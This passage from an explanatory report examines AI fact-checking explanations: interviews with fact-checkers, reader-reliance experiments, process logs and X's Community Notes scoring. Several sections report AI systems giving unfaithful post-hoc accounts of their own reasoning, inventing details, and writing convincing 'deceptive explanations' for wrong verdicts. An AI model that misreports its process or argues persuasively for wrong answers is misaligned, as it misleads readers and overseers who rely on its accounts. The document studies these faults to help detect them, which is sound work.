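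Faithfulness is harder for outsiders to test. Siegel and colleagues designed the simple correlation between *M* and *I* partly because it needs only the text of the answers. The earlier version required the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial systems do not reveal. A journalist could therefore submit a few hundred altered claims to a public fact-checking service and look for patterns. But she usually could not control which pages it retrieved, so she could not tell whether a changed verdict came from her wording or from different search results.

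The operator has the access, but the number of runs is a serious obstacle. If a check took 500 reruns per explanation, as it did for the small models in Bussotti and colleagues' study, a service that published 1,000 fact-checks a day would need 500,000 extra runs daily. An operator could more realistically test a sample and publish how often its verdicts changed when the cited evidence was missing. Readers would learn how faithful the system's explanations tend to be, but not whether a particular explanation is faithful. The operator would also have to say which measure it used, since passage A looks nearly irrelevant by one and decisive by the other.

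## What professional fact-checkers ask of explanations

Professional fact-checkers write explanations for the public, and they often want explanations from the software they use to pick out claims, search for evidence or estimate whether a video is fake. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers about both kinds of explanation.

Three of the ten participants worked in Poland, and the others in Ukraine, Argentina, the United States, Ireland, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and India. Eight worked for fact-checking organisations and two were freelance investigative journalists. Warren and colleagues interviewed each person by video for about an hour in June and July 2024. They asked each person to describe a claim they had checked recently, how they found the evidence, and how they chose and explained the label. They then asked what the person would want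 from an AI assistant at each step. Warren coded the transcripts line by line, and all three researchers grouped the codes into themes. No new themes appeared after the eighth interview.

Warren and colleagues interviewed only ten people, all in English, and relied on the participants' own accounts of their work. They also recruited partly through the mailing list of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which sets the profession's main code of conduct, so some participants may have been repeating principles they had signed up to. The participants' complaints about ChatGPT's wrong answers concern the models of 2024, but their views on what an explanation is for are probably less dated.

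### How they reach a verdict and how they write it up

Several of Warren and colleagues' ten participants (P1 to P10) struggled to say how they reach a verdict. P7, who directs a Polish organisation, spoke of "instinct". P10, in India, said that after almost six years his mind processes misinformation quickly. When pressed, they pointed to the evidence as the basis for their decisions.

Colleagues help check this instinct. At P3's organisation, also in Poland, everyone on the team has to agree before an article is published, because people with different views are less likely to share a bias. P4, an American freelancer, recalled redoing one fact-check about seven times as the story was redrafted. These procedures test the argument for a verdict, regardless of what first suggested the verdict.

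A fact-checker's published article is much tidier than the research behind it. P7 said that research can be chaotic but that the story has to go step by step. Participants acknowledged that their explanations leave out some of the research, especially for complex claims. Under a strict standard of faithfulness, these explanations would fall short, as would most scientists' accounts of their own research.

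P3 described a rule for the summary at the top of an article. The summary lists the arguments as bullet points, which together must completely justify the grade in the last bullet. If they don't, the team stops and works on the article more. This is close to the soundness standard, though the rule does not mention omitted evidence. P3 did not say how often the team responds to a failed summary by changing the grade instead of the argument.

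P3 was stricter about AI. Because such systems are opaque, he said, people have no reason to trust them unconditionally, and "maybe they have a justification, but they do not have a warrant." He did not define the two words, but he probably meant that a justification is a set of reasons for a belief, while a warrant is whatever entitles someone to accept the belief on the source's word. A colleague's word carries some warrant because the team knows how she works and can question her. On this reading, his two remarks are consistent, because it doesn't matter much who wrote an argument that somebody has tested, but trust in an untested output depends on its source.

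### Whether an explanation has to match the tool

Participants disagreed about faithfulness. P5, P6 and P8 wanted explanations that they could easily understand and pass on to readers, even if the tool worked differently. P4 worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology" and said she would have to be pretty confident in it before using such an explanation. Warren and colleagues count three people under this theme but name these four. Their interview guide has no question directly about faithfulness, so the views of the other six participants are unknown, and the study can't show which view is more common.

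P5, a Polish fact-checker, wanted software that detects manipulated video to give her clues that she could show people, though she accepted that it might not work "like that, inside this black box". Elsewhere in the interview she asked for timestamps and screenshots, for example of the second when a speaker's lips move wrongly.

P4, by contrast, was talking about methodology, meaning the steps a tool takes, such as which posts it searched and how it narrowed them down. She said that a specific description of these steps would be really helpful, because journalists know what tweets are. P5 could do without a true account of the detector's internal computation, but nothing she said suggests that she would accept a made-up account of the tool's search. An explanation in plain terms that truthfully reports the tool's steps and leaves out its internal workings might therefore satisfy both of them.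 Warren and colleagues present the disagreement as a tension between understandable and faithful explanations, which is right if explanations can be faithful only to the model's computation.

P5's request still carries a risk, because she also said she doesn't always have the time and expertise to examine footage closely. Suppose a detector reacts to the compression that a phone app adds to videos, and a second program then picks out odd lip movements as the clue. The clue is a good reason if only a fake would produce those movements, whatever the detector reacted to. But if the app caused them by dropping a few frames, the clue is worthless, and P5 may not be able to tell. She would then pass a bad reason on to her readers, whereas a faithful explanation that mentioned compression would have warned her.

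### Readers who can retrace the steps

The participants emphasized replicability most, meaning that readers can repeat the work and see whether they reach the same result. All ten talked about linking to the sources, public data and tools they had used. P6 compared fact-checking to a maths class in which pupils must show their work. P3 described articles that tell readers which website to visit, which database to search and which page to turn to. P5, P9 and P10 preferred free or open-source tools partly because readers can run them too.

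Warren and colleagues conclude that an automated explanation should report the sources the system checked, the search terms it used and why it selected particular sources, in enough detail for someone to reproduce the fact-check. Most research on automated explanations covers only why the evidence supports the verdict.

*The commitments of the Code of Principles*, from the International Fact-Checking Network, requires organisations to identify the source of all significant evidence so that users can replicate the work, except where naming a source would endanger someone. They must use primary sources where suitable ones exist, and check the key elements of a claim against more than one named source unless only one is relevant. They must also set out the relevant evidence for and against the claim, as an explanation must do to be sound.

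The code requires less than P3 does in one respect. An organisation must publish a general statement of its methods on its website, but it does not have to list the searches behind each article. The code does not mention AI tools or require fact-checkers to report their thought processes.

It does deal with hidden influences, by requiring organisations to disclose commercial and other relationships that the public might reasonably think could affect the findings. A reader who learns that a company funds the fact-checker can decide how far to trust an article about that company. Nobody has to prove that the money made a difference. An automated service could similarly disclose its operator's instructions, the sites it blocks and any reliability ratings it attaches to sources, even if nobody knows how much each one affected a given verdict.

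The code also requires the same standards of evidence for equivalent claims, whoever made them. A system would break this rule if it rated the politician with 37 schools "mostly true" and the one with 37 clinics "false" because of their parties. A single article can't show whether an organisation follows the rule. Independent assessors review applicants against the code's criteria.

### A true record of the process

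These practices suggest a standard between soundness and faithfulness. An explanation may order its argument for clarity and leave out the model's internal computation. But every claim in it about the process, such as what the system searched for, opened, ran or failed to find, must be true, and a record of the process must be available to confirm it. Human fact-checkers already work roughly this way, since they rearrange their steps and leave some out, but none of the ten defended making steps up.

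Fact-checking software needs to keep a stricter record of its work than a human organisation does. A language model asked afterwards how it worked may write a plausible account, like the model that described carrying digits when it had added the numbers differently. The record should therefore be a log produced by the program that runs the searches, not the model's own description. It should include the searches that led nowhere and the pages that the system discarded. A human organisation can leave these out more safely because colleagues have reviewed the work. At the British organisation Full Fact, for instance, humans write every fact-check and at least two senior team members review it, according to its *How we use AI in our editorial work*. A fully automated service may have no such reviewers. It would also need to save dated copies of the pages, because the same search can return different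 results a week later.

Suppose a system checks the claim that crime in a town has doubled under its mayor and publishes this explanation: "False. Recorded offences rose only 4 percent, and we found no sign that the police had changed how they count." A reader can confirm the 4 percent figure in the police table. But the system's log shows only one search, for the town's total number of offences, and one page opened. The system never looked for a change in counting, so "we found no sign" is misleading. The police had in fact begun to count online fraud, and without those offences the total would have fallen. The log doesn't contain the fraud figures, but an editor can see from it which search the system left out.

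The log matters most for verdicts that rest on a lack of evidence, which P3 thought worth publishing because "the lack of information is also information."

| Fault | What a true process record would show |
|---|---|
| The explanation cites a table that the system never opened | The table is missing from the log |
| The explanation reports "no evidence" after a poor search | The few search terms and pages |
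| The operator told the system to ignore certain sources | The instruction, if the record includes instructions and filters |
| A source's reliability label changed the verdict | The label, but not its effect |
| The system opened the right table but took its verdict from the claim's wording | Nothing unusual |
| The speaker's party changed the rating | Nothing unusual in one log; two logs side by side might show similar evidence and different ratings |

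The last two faults need tests on the model, because a log shows which pages a system opened but not whether it used them.

The record also can't determine how strict a rating should be. Two people may retrace every step, agree on the evidence, and still choose different labels. Human fact-checkers often disagree on ratings, according to research that found very low agreement between those of two major organisations.

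### A system that 103 journalists rated

That comparison comes up in *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild* (Altoe, Pinto and Pinto, 2025), which presents a fact-checker that shows its intermediate steps. Its language model first writes ten yes-or-no questions about the claim, five assuming it is true and five assuming it is false. The system searches the web for each question, summarises up to ten pages, and answers "yes", "no" or "unverified". It then counts the answers of each kind in each group, which gives six numbers. A small classifier trained on 539 claims turns those numbers into one of PolitiFact's six labels. A language model then uses the questions, summaries and label to write an article explaining the verdict.

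Altoe and colleagues recruited 103 people registered as journalists on Prolific, a site for finding research participants. Of these, 93 percent had fact-checking experience. The participants read a description of the process, saw one worked example, and rated the system's output for five claims.

Most of the ratings were favourable. About 56 percent of participants found the process highly or exceptionally explainable, and 62 percent gave its trustworthiness one of the top two ratings. In 60 percent of evaluations, they judged the machine's summary more credible and rigorous than the one a human fact-checker had written. But only 38 percent found the way the system chose and validated its sources highly or exceptionally transparent. Like Warren's participants, some wanted to know about the search as well as the argument, and their written comments asked for clear criteria for selecting sources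 and assessing bias.

The ratings are weak evidence of whether the explanations were sound. Participants didn't have to open the sources or use the system on their own work. Altoe and colleagues had also introduced the study as research on making fact-checking more explainable, transparent and trustworthy, which may have encouraged high marks. The machine's summary was judged factually aligned with the human one in only 67 percent of evaluations. When the two differ, at least one may be wrong or incomplete, and a credibility rating doesn't show which.

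The study doesn't address faithfulness either, although the system's design makes it unusually easy to discuss. In the basic version, the verdict depends only on the six counts. For the 50-year unemployment claim, the ten questions might include "Is the present rate below 4 percent?", "Has the rate fallen since last year?" and "Was the rate lower at any time in the past 50 years?" The answer to each is yes, but only the last answer settles the claim, and it counts for no more than any other "yes" in its group. Altoe and colleagues noticed some redundancy among the questions, so one fact may also count more than once.

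If the classifier answered "false", the article would probably lead with the 3.8 percent rate, which would be a sound argument but not how the system decided. If the counts produced "mostly true" instead, the language model would have to argue for that label with the 3.8 percent figure in its input. Adding a sentence such as "four of the ten answers counted against the claim" would describe the decision better. Journalists can already see most of the process record, since the system shows them its questions, pages, summaries and answers.

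Altoe and colleagues propose to address the concern about sources by using ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites, to filter out unreliable ones. The classifier would not see the ratings, so it would avoid the shortcut that Su and colleagues found in models that read reliability labels directly. But the filter would also remove pages before anyone saw them, so the record would have to list what it removed. The current version of their system already blocks some sites, including those of other fact-checkers, and publishes the list so that users can change it.

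### What tool users need and what readers need

Warren's participants distinguished between the explanations they give readers and the ones they need from their tools. Readers need an argument they can follow and sources they can open. Participants said they can't predict how much a reader already knows, so they assume very little knowledge.

As users of a tool, fact-checkers have to decide whether to rely on its output. They wanted it to point to the relevant part of a document or recording so that they could check it quickly. Several found confidence scores unhelpful, and P7 asked what the difference between 65 and 74 was supposed to mean. P3 said that a score of 70 percent alone would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a reason for the doubt, such as a key report coming from a scientist with several retracted papers. Seven participants wanted to know where a tool came from,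 and especially what data its developers had trained it on. P9, in Nigeria, had found that transcription tools could not handle his accent, which he might have expected if he had known what data they were trained on.

Technical openness did not always help. One developer gave P4 a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which she said no journalist would understand. P9 learned more by watching a tool at work. He noticed that Full Fact's software for monitoring live debates tended to flag sentences containing figures or words such as "highest" and "lowest". Relying on these cues is sensible when looking for checkable claims, but it would be a serious fault in a program that gives verdicts. P9's theory was rough, but it was about what actually drove the output and helped him judge the tool's suggestions.

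It is less clear how much fact-checkers insist on such knowledge. Wolfe and Mitra (2024), in *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking*, interviewed 38 people at 29 organisations, who named lack of transparency among their concerns. But Dierickx, Sirén-Heikel and Lindén (2024), in *Outsourcing, Augmenting, or Complicating*, interviewed 17 professionals at four Nordic organisations and concluded that poor explainability made them more cautious but did not decide whether they adopted or rejected a tool. One Danish manager, who used a feed of possible false claims from Facebook, doubted that even the company knew how its algorithm worked. The evidence on generative AI tools is thin, because only six people took part in the later round of interviews that covered them, and each interview lasted 4 to 12 minutes.

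The difference probably comes partly from the questions, since people ask for more when they imagine an ideal assistant than when they describe the tools they use. Practice seems closer to the Nordic account. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) found that 53.3 percent of the 141 organisations surveyed in February 2026 had built AI tools into their work. One such tool, a verification assistant described in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026), is part of a browser plugin with over 140,000 users, and its developers still list more explainable output as future work.

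Organisations are also working out what to tell readers about these tools. The Croatian fact-checker Faktograf (2025) promises in its AI policy to publish which AI tools it uses and for what purposes, and an editor must verify any AI-generated content in its journalism. Among the 130 organisations that answered the survey's question on disclosure, 40 percent tell readers when AI played a significant part in a fact-check, 4.6 percent do not, and 51.5 percent said the question did not apply to them. Disclosing that AI helped gives readers some information, but much less than a process record would.

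P5 said of her readers, "They have to trust me, and the tools that I use as well." A fact-checker who uses a tool to inform the public can test it, discard doubtful clues and take responsibility for the result. Readers who get verdicts directly from a service have to judge the tool as well as the argument, usually without the chance P9 had to watch how it handles other people's claims.

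## Experiments on how readers use explanations

In most experiments on how readers use explanations, researchers recruit people online and show them claims with an AI system's verdicts, some right and some wrong. Different groups get different explanations, and the researchers record which verdicts people accept and how much they say they trust the system.

### Trust and well-placed trust

Explanations can lead readers to trust a system more than it deserves. Consider a hypothetical system that gets 80 of 100 verdicts right. If its explanations convince readers of 95 percent of the right verdicts and 70 percent of the wrong ones, readers accept 90 verdicts. If the rates are 90 and 30 percent, readers accept only 78, but their trust is better placed because the gap between the two rates is 60 points instead of 25.

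To reveal that gap, researchers have to include wrong verdicts and see what people do with them, because asking people how much they trust a system can't show it.

### Convincing texts for wrong verdicts

In an early fact-checking experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each. The claims came from a set of 200 that people had written to fool others, half of them false. Workers who saw only the claims got 59 percent right. Those who also read an explanation by GPT-3.5, which included its verdict, got 74 percent right. Those who read ten Wikipedia paragraphs instead got 73 percent right, but they took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with about one minute for those who read the explanation.

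The model's verdict was right for 78 percent of the claims, and readers of its explanations judged 87 percent of those claims correctly. On the claims the model got wrong, its explanations left readers worse off than no explanation, with only 35 percent judged correctly compared with 49 percent, about as good as guessing, among people who saw none.

Readers who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, and then confirmed both facts. Newer models write more consistently, so their explanations probably lack this cue. Each group had only 16 people, so I would treat the percentages as rough.

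Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, separated the effect of an AI system's explanation from that of its label. They asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw the system's label, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their rating. Some also saw an explanation for the label. A wrong label on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a wrong explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a wrong explanation lowered it by another 0.72. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), had 1,192 participants, apparently because it included people who judged trivia.

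People who did well on a test of careful thinking were no less likely to be misled by wrong explanations. These explanations misled people less when the reasons didn't logically support the label, which suggests that readers notice some bad arguments.

Danry and colleagues also found that wrong explanations changed people's beliefs more than correct ones did, and they suggest novelty and emotion as possible causes. A simpler reason may be that correct explanations often confirm what readers already think, which leaves little room for their ratings to move. The comparison was also not part of their preregistered analysis.

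In this study, a "deceptive" explanation argues for the wrong label. The researchers had GPT-3 complete the sentences "This is true because" and "This is false because" for each headline, and then selected the best texts. They never had the model classify the headlines, so the honest and deceptive explanations were both post-hoc rationalizations. The experiment therefore shows how unsound arguments affect readers, but it can't show the effect of unfaithfulness.

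### Explanations that people rate highly

In *Beyond Transparency*, Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which 406 people judged news items on a fact-checking dashboard. Everyone saw the item, its source and the system's rating of how true it was. In addition, 140 people saw highlighted passages and a readability score, 133 saw a short written explanation, and 133 saw nothing more. Both kinds of explanation raised people's ratings of usefulness and clarity. The group with written explanations had the highest median accuracy but also the widest spread. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that explanations do not consistently improve performance and can make people overconfident.

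Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, had described what appears to be the same experiment more favourably, with 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists. Crowdworkers were right 73 percent of the time on their own and 82 percent with the system, which itself rated six of the eight items correctly (75 percent). Journalists scored 88 percent alone and 89 percent with it. Written explanations helped the crowdworkers most and brought them close to the journalists. But only eight to ten journalists used each version of the system, too few to distinguish a small difference from none.

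Crowdworkers also said they trusted the system more when it gave explanations, although it made the same two mistakes in every version. People agreed with it less often on those two items, and journalists were much less likely than crowdworkers to accept the mistakes. Expertise probably affects how readers judge the explanation as well as the label. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a doctor may spot flawed reasoning in a diagnosis that a layperson finds convincing.

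The researchers simulated the system in this experiment, setting the ratings themselves and basing the written explanations on the work of human fact-checkers at Snopes. The explanations could not be faithful to a model, because no model reached a verdict, but they still raised trust. Readers can't see whether an explanation is faithful, so their trust must depend on something else, such as how well it reads.

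### Evidence within reach

The three researchers who had interviewed fact-checkers later ran an experiment that showed readers the evidence alongside the explanation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 208 people from English-speaking countries and gave each of them eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. A small open model had labelled each claim true or false based on two documents about it, with a percentage for its certainty. The team chose the claims so that the model was right about four and wrong about four, and so that its certainty was above 50 percent for two claims in each group.

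Participants had five minutes per claim and could open either document in the same window by clicking a box. They then chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

Each person saw one of three kinds of explanation. One claim, which the model judged false, was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The verdict explanation said that the claim distorts a quotation, which actually says that a windmill on a good site could repay the energy within three years. The uncertainty explanation, which the team generated with CLUE, listed the phrases that agreed or conflicted and described how each affected the model's certainty. The control group read only that the system had judged the claim false with 31 percent certainty.

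| Explanation | Used the prediction when it was right | Used it when it was wrong | Trust score (10 to 50) | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the verdict | 76% | 39% | 33.9 | 57% |
| For the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 33.4 | 55% |
| None (verdict restated) | 73% | 36% | 32.0 | 83% |

The explanations made no statistically detectable difference to reliance, trust or people's confidence in their decisions. All three groups made good decisions 68 to 70 percent of the time, where a good decision means using a right prediction or not using a wrong one. The study had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. For example, people with verdict explanations used wrong predictions four percentage points more often than the control group, a difference that may be real but too small for the study to detect.

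Participants responded to the certainty figure, using 63 percent of the predictions with high certainty and 47 percent of those with low certainty. In this set of claims, however, the figure was unrelated to whether a prediction was correct, so it could not have helped them.

People said they had used the evidence in 68 percent of their decisions, the explanation in 52 percent and their own knowledge in 20 percent. The explanation came close to the evidence only in the group with uncertainty explanations, where people reported using the explanation in 59 percent of decisions and the evidence in 65 percent. But people with a written explanation were less likely to open every document. Warren and colleagues think the explanation often gave them enough to decide. This could save readers time, but it could also stop them from finding an omission. Good decisions did not become rarer, which favours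 the view that the explanations saved time without doing harm, at least for eight claims with two documents each.

High usefulness ratings are weak evidence that an explanation helped readers. Verdict explanations scored 5.1 out of 7, but the control text, which added no information to what was already on the screen, scored 4.7.

The results on trust also seem inconsistent. Across all participants, people who trusted the system more used its predictions more (a correlation of 0.43), but within each of the three groups the correlation is negative, from −0.17 to −0.35. Since the groups had nearly the same average trust and reliance, the two results can hardly both be true, and one set of signs is probably a mistake. The paper also reports that people who trusted the system more used the evidence less, which is plausible, but the correlation is small (−0.29).

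### Why these readers resisted wrong verdicts

Readers in this experiment used a wrong prediction 39 percent of the time when it came with a verdict explanation. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, readers went along with 65 percent of the wrong explanations. Having the evidence may not by itself explain the difference. When Si and colleagues showed the ten Wikipedia paragraphs alongside the explanation, accuracy on the wrong explanations rose only from 35 to 43 percent, which could be chance. Those paragraphs came to nearly 1,900 words per claim, and their readers may have found the relevant sentence less easily than people who had two documents and an explanation that pointed to passages in them.

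The answer options also differed. Readers in the older experiment had to answer "true" or "false", while those in the newer one could choose to do more research, a safe answer for anyone in doubt. Warren and colleagues added this option and the time limit because people in trial sessions had read the documents and ignored the AI. The changes made the task a better test of reliance on AI, but nobody knows how many of the participants who chose more research would otherwise have reached the right answer.

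The team left out the names of the sources and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Participants complained about this, and some judged reliability by whether a document contained figures, which is a poor test because a document can give correct figures and still mislead. In the dashboard experiment, about 69 percent of answers to an open question about judging news mentioned the source's reputation.

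### How often people open sources

Nearly two-thirds of the participants in the 2026 experiment opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. This is an unusually high rate of checking. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment on answering questions with a language model's help, participants clicked on at least one source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. Warren and colleagues cite a study of health questions in which the figure was about 7 percent.

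The 2026 experiment put the documents inside the page, while the other studies linked to outside websites. Its participants were also paid to do a task about checking claims. The rate among people reading fact-checks on their phones is probably closer to 7 percent than to two-thirds, although a publisher could raise it by printing the relevant row of the table under the verdict.

Sources seem to help even when few people open them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Warren and colleagues suspect that the names of the linked sites accounted for much of the effect. The researchers had checked beforehand that the links led to accurate information, which a public service may not do. If readers trust a claim because of a link they haven't opened, they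 will trust it just as much when the link leads to a reputable page that doesn't support it.

### Faults that readers miss

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how well people notice different faults in a model's reasoning from the text alone. They gave each of 800 online workers a picture with a short story, a model's judgment of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning, which either had no fault or contained one planted fault. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error.

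Readers reported an error in 69 percent of the texts that contradicted themselves and 66 percent of those with invented details, but in only 39 percent of those that skipped an important step. They also reported errors in 16 percent of the clean texts, so even the 39 percent overstates how often they spotted the missing step. Trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.2 for clean reasoning to 2.2 for invented details, but only to 2.9 for omissions. Omissions were the most common fault in the unaltered reasoning that the team examined from six models.

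Readers of fact-checks may do better than these participants because, unlike moral judgments, factual claims can sometimes be checked against official figures. But the participants were explicitly asked about errors, and ordinary readers aren't. Park and colleagues also found that a confident tone made people less likely to report an error. The soundness standard forbids omissions, which are the fault readers are worst at finding, so if a publisher relies on readers to enforce it, most omissions will get through.

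### Arguments on both sides

One way to make readers more critical is to also show them the case against the verdict, as Miller proposed with evaluative AI. Si and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one text arguing that a claim was true and another arguing that it was false. When the model's ordinary explanation was wrong, showing readers both texts instead raised their accuracy from 35 to 56 percent. When the ordinary explanation was right, showing both texts lowered accuracy from 87 to 73 percent, because the model could often write a convincing case for the wrong side. For example, its text supporting a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre included a made-up ranking for him.

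Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the idea on people who could not check the answers. They gave high-school graduates, 25 for each kind of explanation, eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. An AI system had solved half of the problems correctly. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.

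| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their results support a milder conclusion. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 5, so it did inform people a little. The team measured false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and it was highest, at 47 percent, among people who saw no explanation. The differences are small for groups of this size, and the ordering could easily change in a larger study.

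Showing readers arguments on both sides worked best at stopping them from accepting wrong answers, but it also led them to reject more right ones, so whether it helps overall depends on how often the system is wrong. In the older experiment, readers given paired texts did 21 points better on claims the model got wrong and 14 points worse on claims it got right. These effects balance when the system is wrong about 40 percent of the time. The exam problems give nearly the same result (11 points gained, 7 lost). Both experiments used systems that made many mistakes. For a service that is wrong about one claim in ten, two-sided texts would help overall only if accepting a wrong verdict did more than about six times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The difference in harm may be that large for medical claims, but probably not for claims about baseball.

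### Telling readers how the answer came about

The full reasoning in the exam study comes closest to showing readers the model's process, because the model wrote it before answering. It made people more willing to accept answers, mostly correct ones. But participants rated the reasoning and its summary as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer. They gave higher ratings to arguments that a different model had written afterwards. Readers' sense that they understand a system is evidently a poor sign that the explanation is faithful.

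Palod and colleagues also cite a study by Sharma and others in which people found answers with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones, as long as they saw only one at a time. We would expect this if readers can't detect faithfulness. But researchers use "unfaithful" in several senses, so the study may have tested explanations that argue badly rather than ones that misreport a model's reasons.

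Incomplete information about a system can also mislead. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) showed people a law graduate's profile with a model's decision about the bar exam, and gave some of them extra material such as the model's accuracy statistics. As the title indicates, people supported models that discriminated heavily, which an accuracy score doesn't reveal. A process record could gain similar undeserved trust if readers took its length as a sign of care.

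The windmill explanations also included a claim about how the AI system reached its verdict. Warren and colleagues had each verdict explanation begin by identifying the parts of the evidence "with the most impact on the AI system's predicted verdict", which is a claim that the explanation is faithful to the model. Nobody tested whether this claim was true, and no group read the same text without it, so the experiment can't show whether it affected readers.

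### The missing experiment

These experiments vary whether the verdict is right, whether the text contains a fault, or how much readers can see. They give good evidence of how people respond to unsound arguments. None of them keeps the argument the same while varying whether it is faithful to the model or whether readers learn that it may not be. No published experiment on fact-checking seems to do this.

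Varying faithfulness alone would be pointless, because readers would see identical pages. If two systems print the same sentence about the 3.8 percent rate but only one used that figure, their readers must respond identically on average. Faithfulness can affect readers only if the text changes, if someone tells them about it, or if they see enough verdicts to notice a pattern. The experiment therefore has to vary what readers are told.

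Researchers could build two fact-checkers for claims about statistics. One would extract the figures and use ordinary code to compare them. In the other, a language model would choose the verdict and a second model would then write the explanation. The researchers would keep only the claims on which both systems gave the same verdict, and show the same explanation for both. One group of readers would see only the explanation. A second group would see it with the statement "The system reached this verdict by comparing the figures below", and a third would see it with the statement "A second program wrote this text after the verdict, and it may not give the real reasons". Each statement would be true of the system it described. Half of the readers in each group would be able to open the official table with one click.

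The experiment also needs cases where both systems give the same wrong verdict. Giving both an outdated table would produce some, and a reader who opened the current table could catch the mistake.

If the warning made people reject right and wrong verdicts equally often, it would reduce trust without helping them tell the two apart. If it mainly made them reject wrong verdicts, probably because more people opened the table, publishers would have a reason to print it even if they cared only about soundness. If the statement that the system had compared the figures made people less likely to open the table, it could do harm when the table was out of date, even if it was a faithful account of what the system did.

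A study like this would need to be larger than most of those above. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 36 to 26 percent in how often readers accept wrong verdicts, the researchers would need about 330 judgments of wrong verdicts per group. If each person judged four wrong verdicts, that would take at least 83 people per group, or about 500 in all. The study would actually need more people than this, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

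A second part could test whether faithful explanations help people predict the system's verdicts, which is what they are supposed to do best. Here the two groups would have to read different texts. For a series of claims containing "lowest in", one group would read sound arguments from the phrase-matching model, and the other would read its real reason, the wording. Both groups would then predict its verdict on the claim that unemployment is at its lowest in three years. If faithful explanations work as their defenders expect, more people in the group that saw the real reason would predict "false" and know not to believe that verdict.

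A half-hour session could not show whether a warning still works after people have seen it under hundreds of verdicts. A publisher could test this by showing the warning to a random half of its readers for several months and comparing how many in each half open the sources.

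## Fact-checking services in public use and what they disclose

Several services correct claims in public, and they differ in how much they disclose about where the corrections come from. X (formerly Twitter) has two. Through Community Notes, users and AI programs write short corrections with sources, which can appear beneath misleading posts. Users can also ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, whether a post is true.

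Grok covers many posts that have no Community Note. *Fact-check?* (2026) examines 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Of these, 84.4 percent had no note of any kind, and only 968 displayed one, usually after someone had asked Grok. *Asking Grok* (2026) also reports little overlap between the two services.

### How a note gets onto a post

On X, one contributor proposes a note and others rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X doesn't simply count the votes, because a large political group could then push through whatever suited it. Its scoring program looks for agreement among people who usually disagree. In simplified form, it fits every rating to

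rating ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generously rater *u* tends to rate, and f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a viewpoint scale that the program infers from past ratings. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's appeal across viewpoints. X displays the note if i_n is high enough.

Suppose 80 raters sit at +1 on the viewpoint scale and 20 at −1, μ is 0.5, and no rater is more generous than another. All 80 rate note A helpful (1) and all 20 rate it not helpful (0), while 70 percent of each side rate note B helpful. A has more helpful ratings, 80 against 70, but B scores higher because its i_n is higher. A's ratings fit f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and B's fit f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.2. The real program also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, and a note needs about ten ratings to appear.

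Raters can tick reasons for their rating. The list in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) includes good sources, important context and unbiased language as reasons to rate a note helpful, and missing key points, unreliable sources, speculation and incorrectness as reasons to rate it unhelpful. These reasons are close to the soundness standard, including its rule about omissions. None of them concerns how the author reached the conclusion, which raters can't see. A note by someone with a grudge against the poster can appear if people who don't share the grudge find it helpful.

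Community Notes is a large example of a service that judges arguments without considering where they came from. Some evidence suggests that its notes are accurate. A 2024 study cited by X's Community Notes team found that 97 percent of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, though all of them were written before AI writers joined.

But raters also reject well-founded notes. Renée DiResta, who has studied rumours over several election cycles, describes one such case in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). An influencer posted screenshots of changing vote counts as proof of fraud in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the allegations. People and AI programs both wrote notes, but none passed the rating process. Readers who saw no note under the post could have concluded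 that nobody had a good reply.

### Notes written by AI

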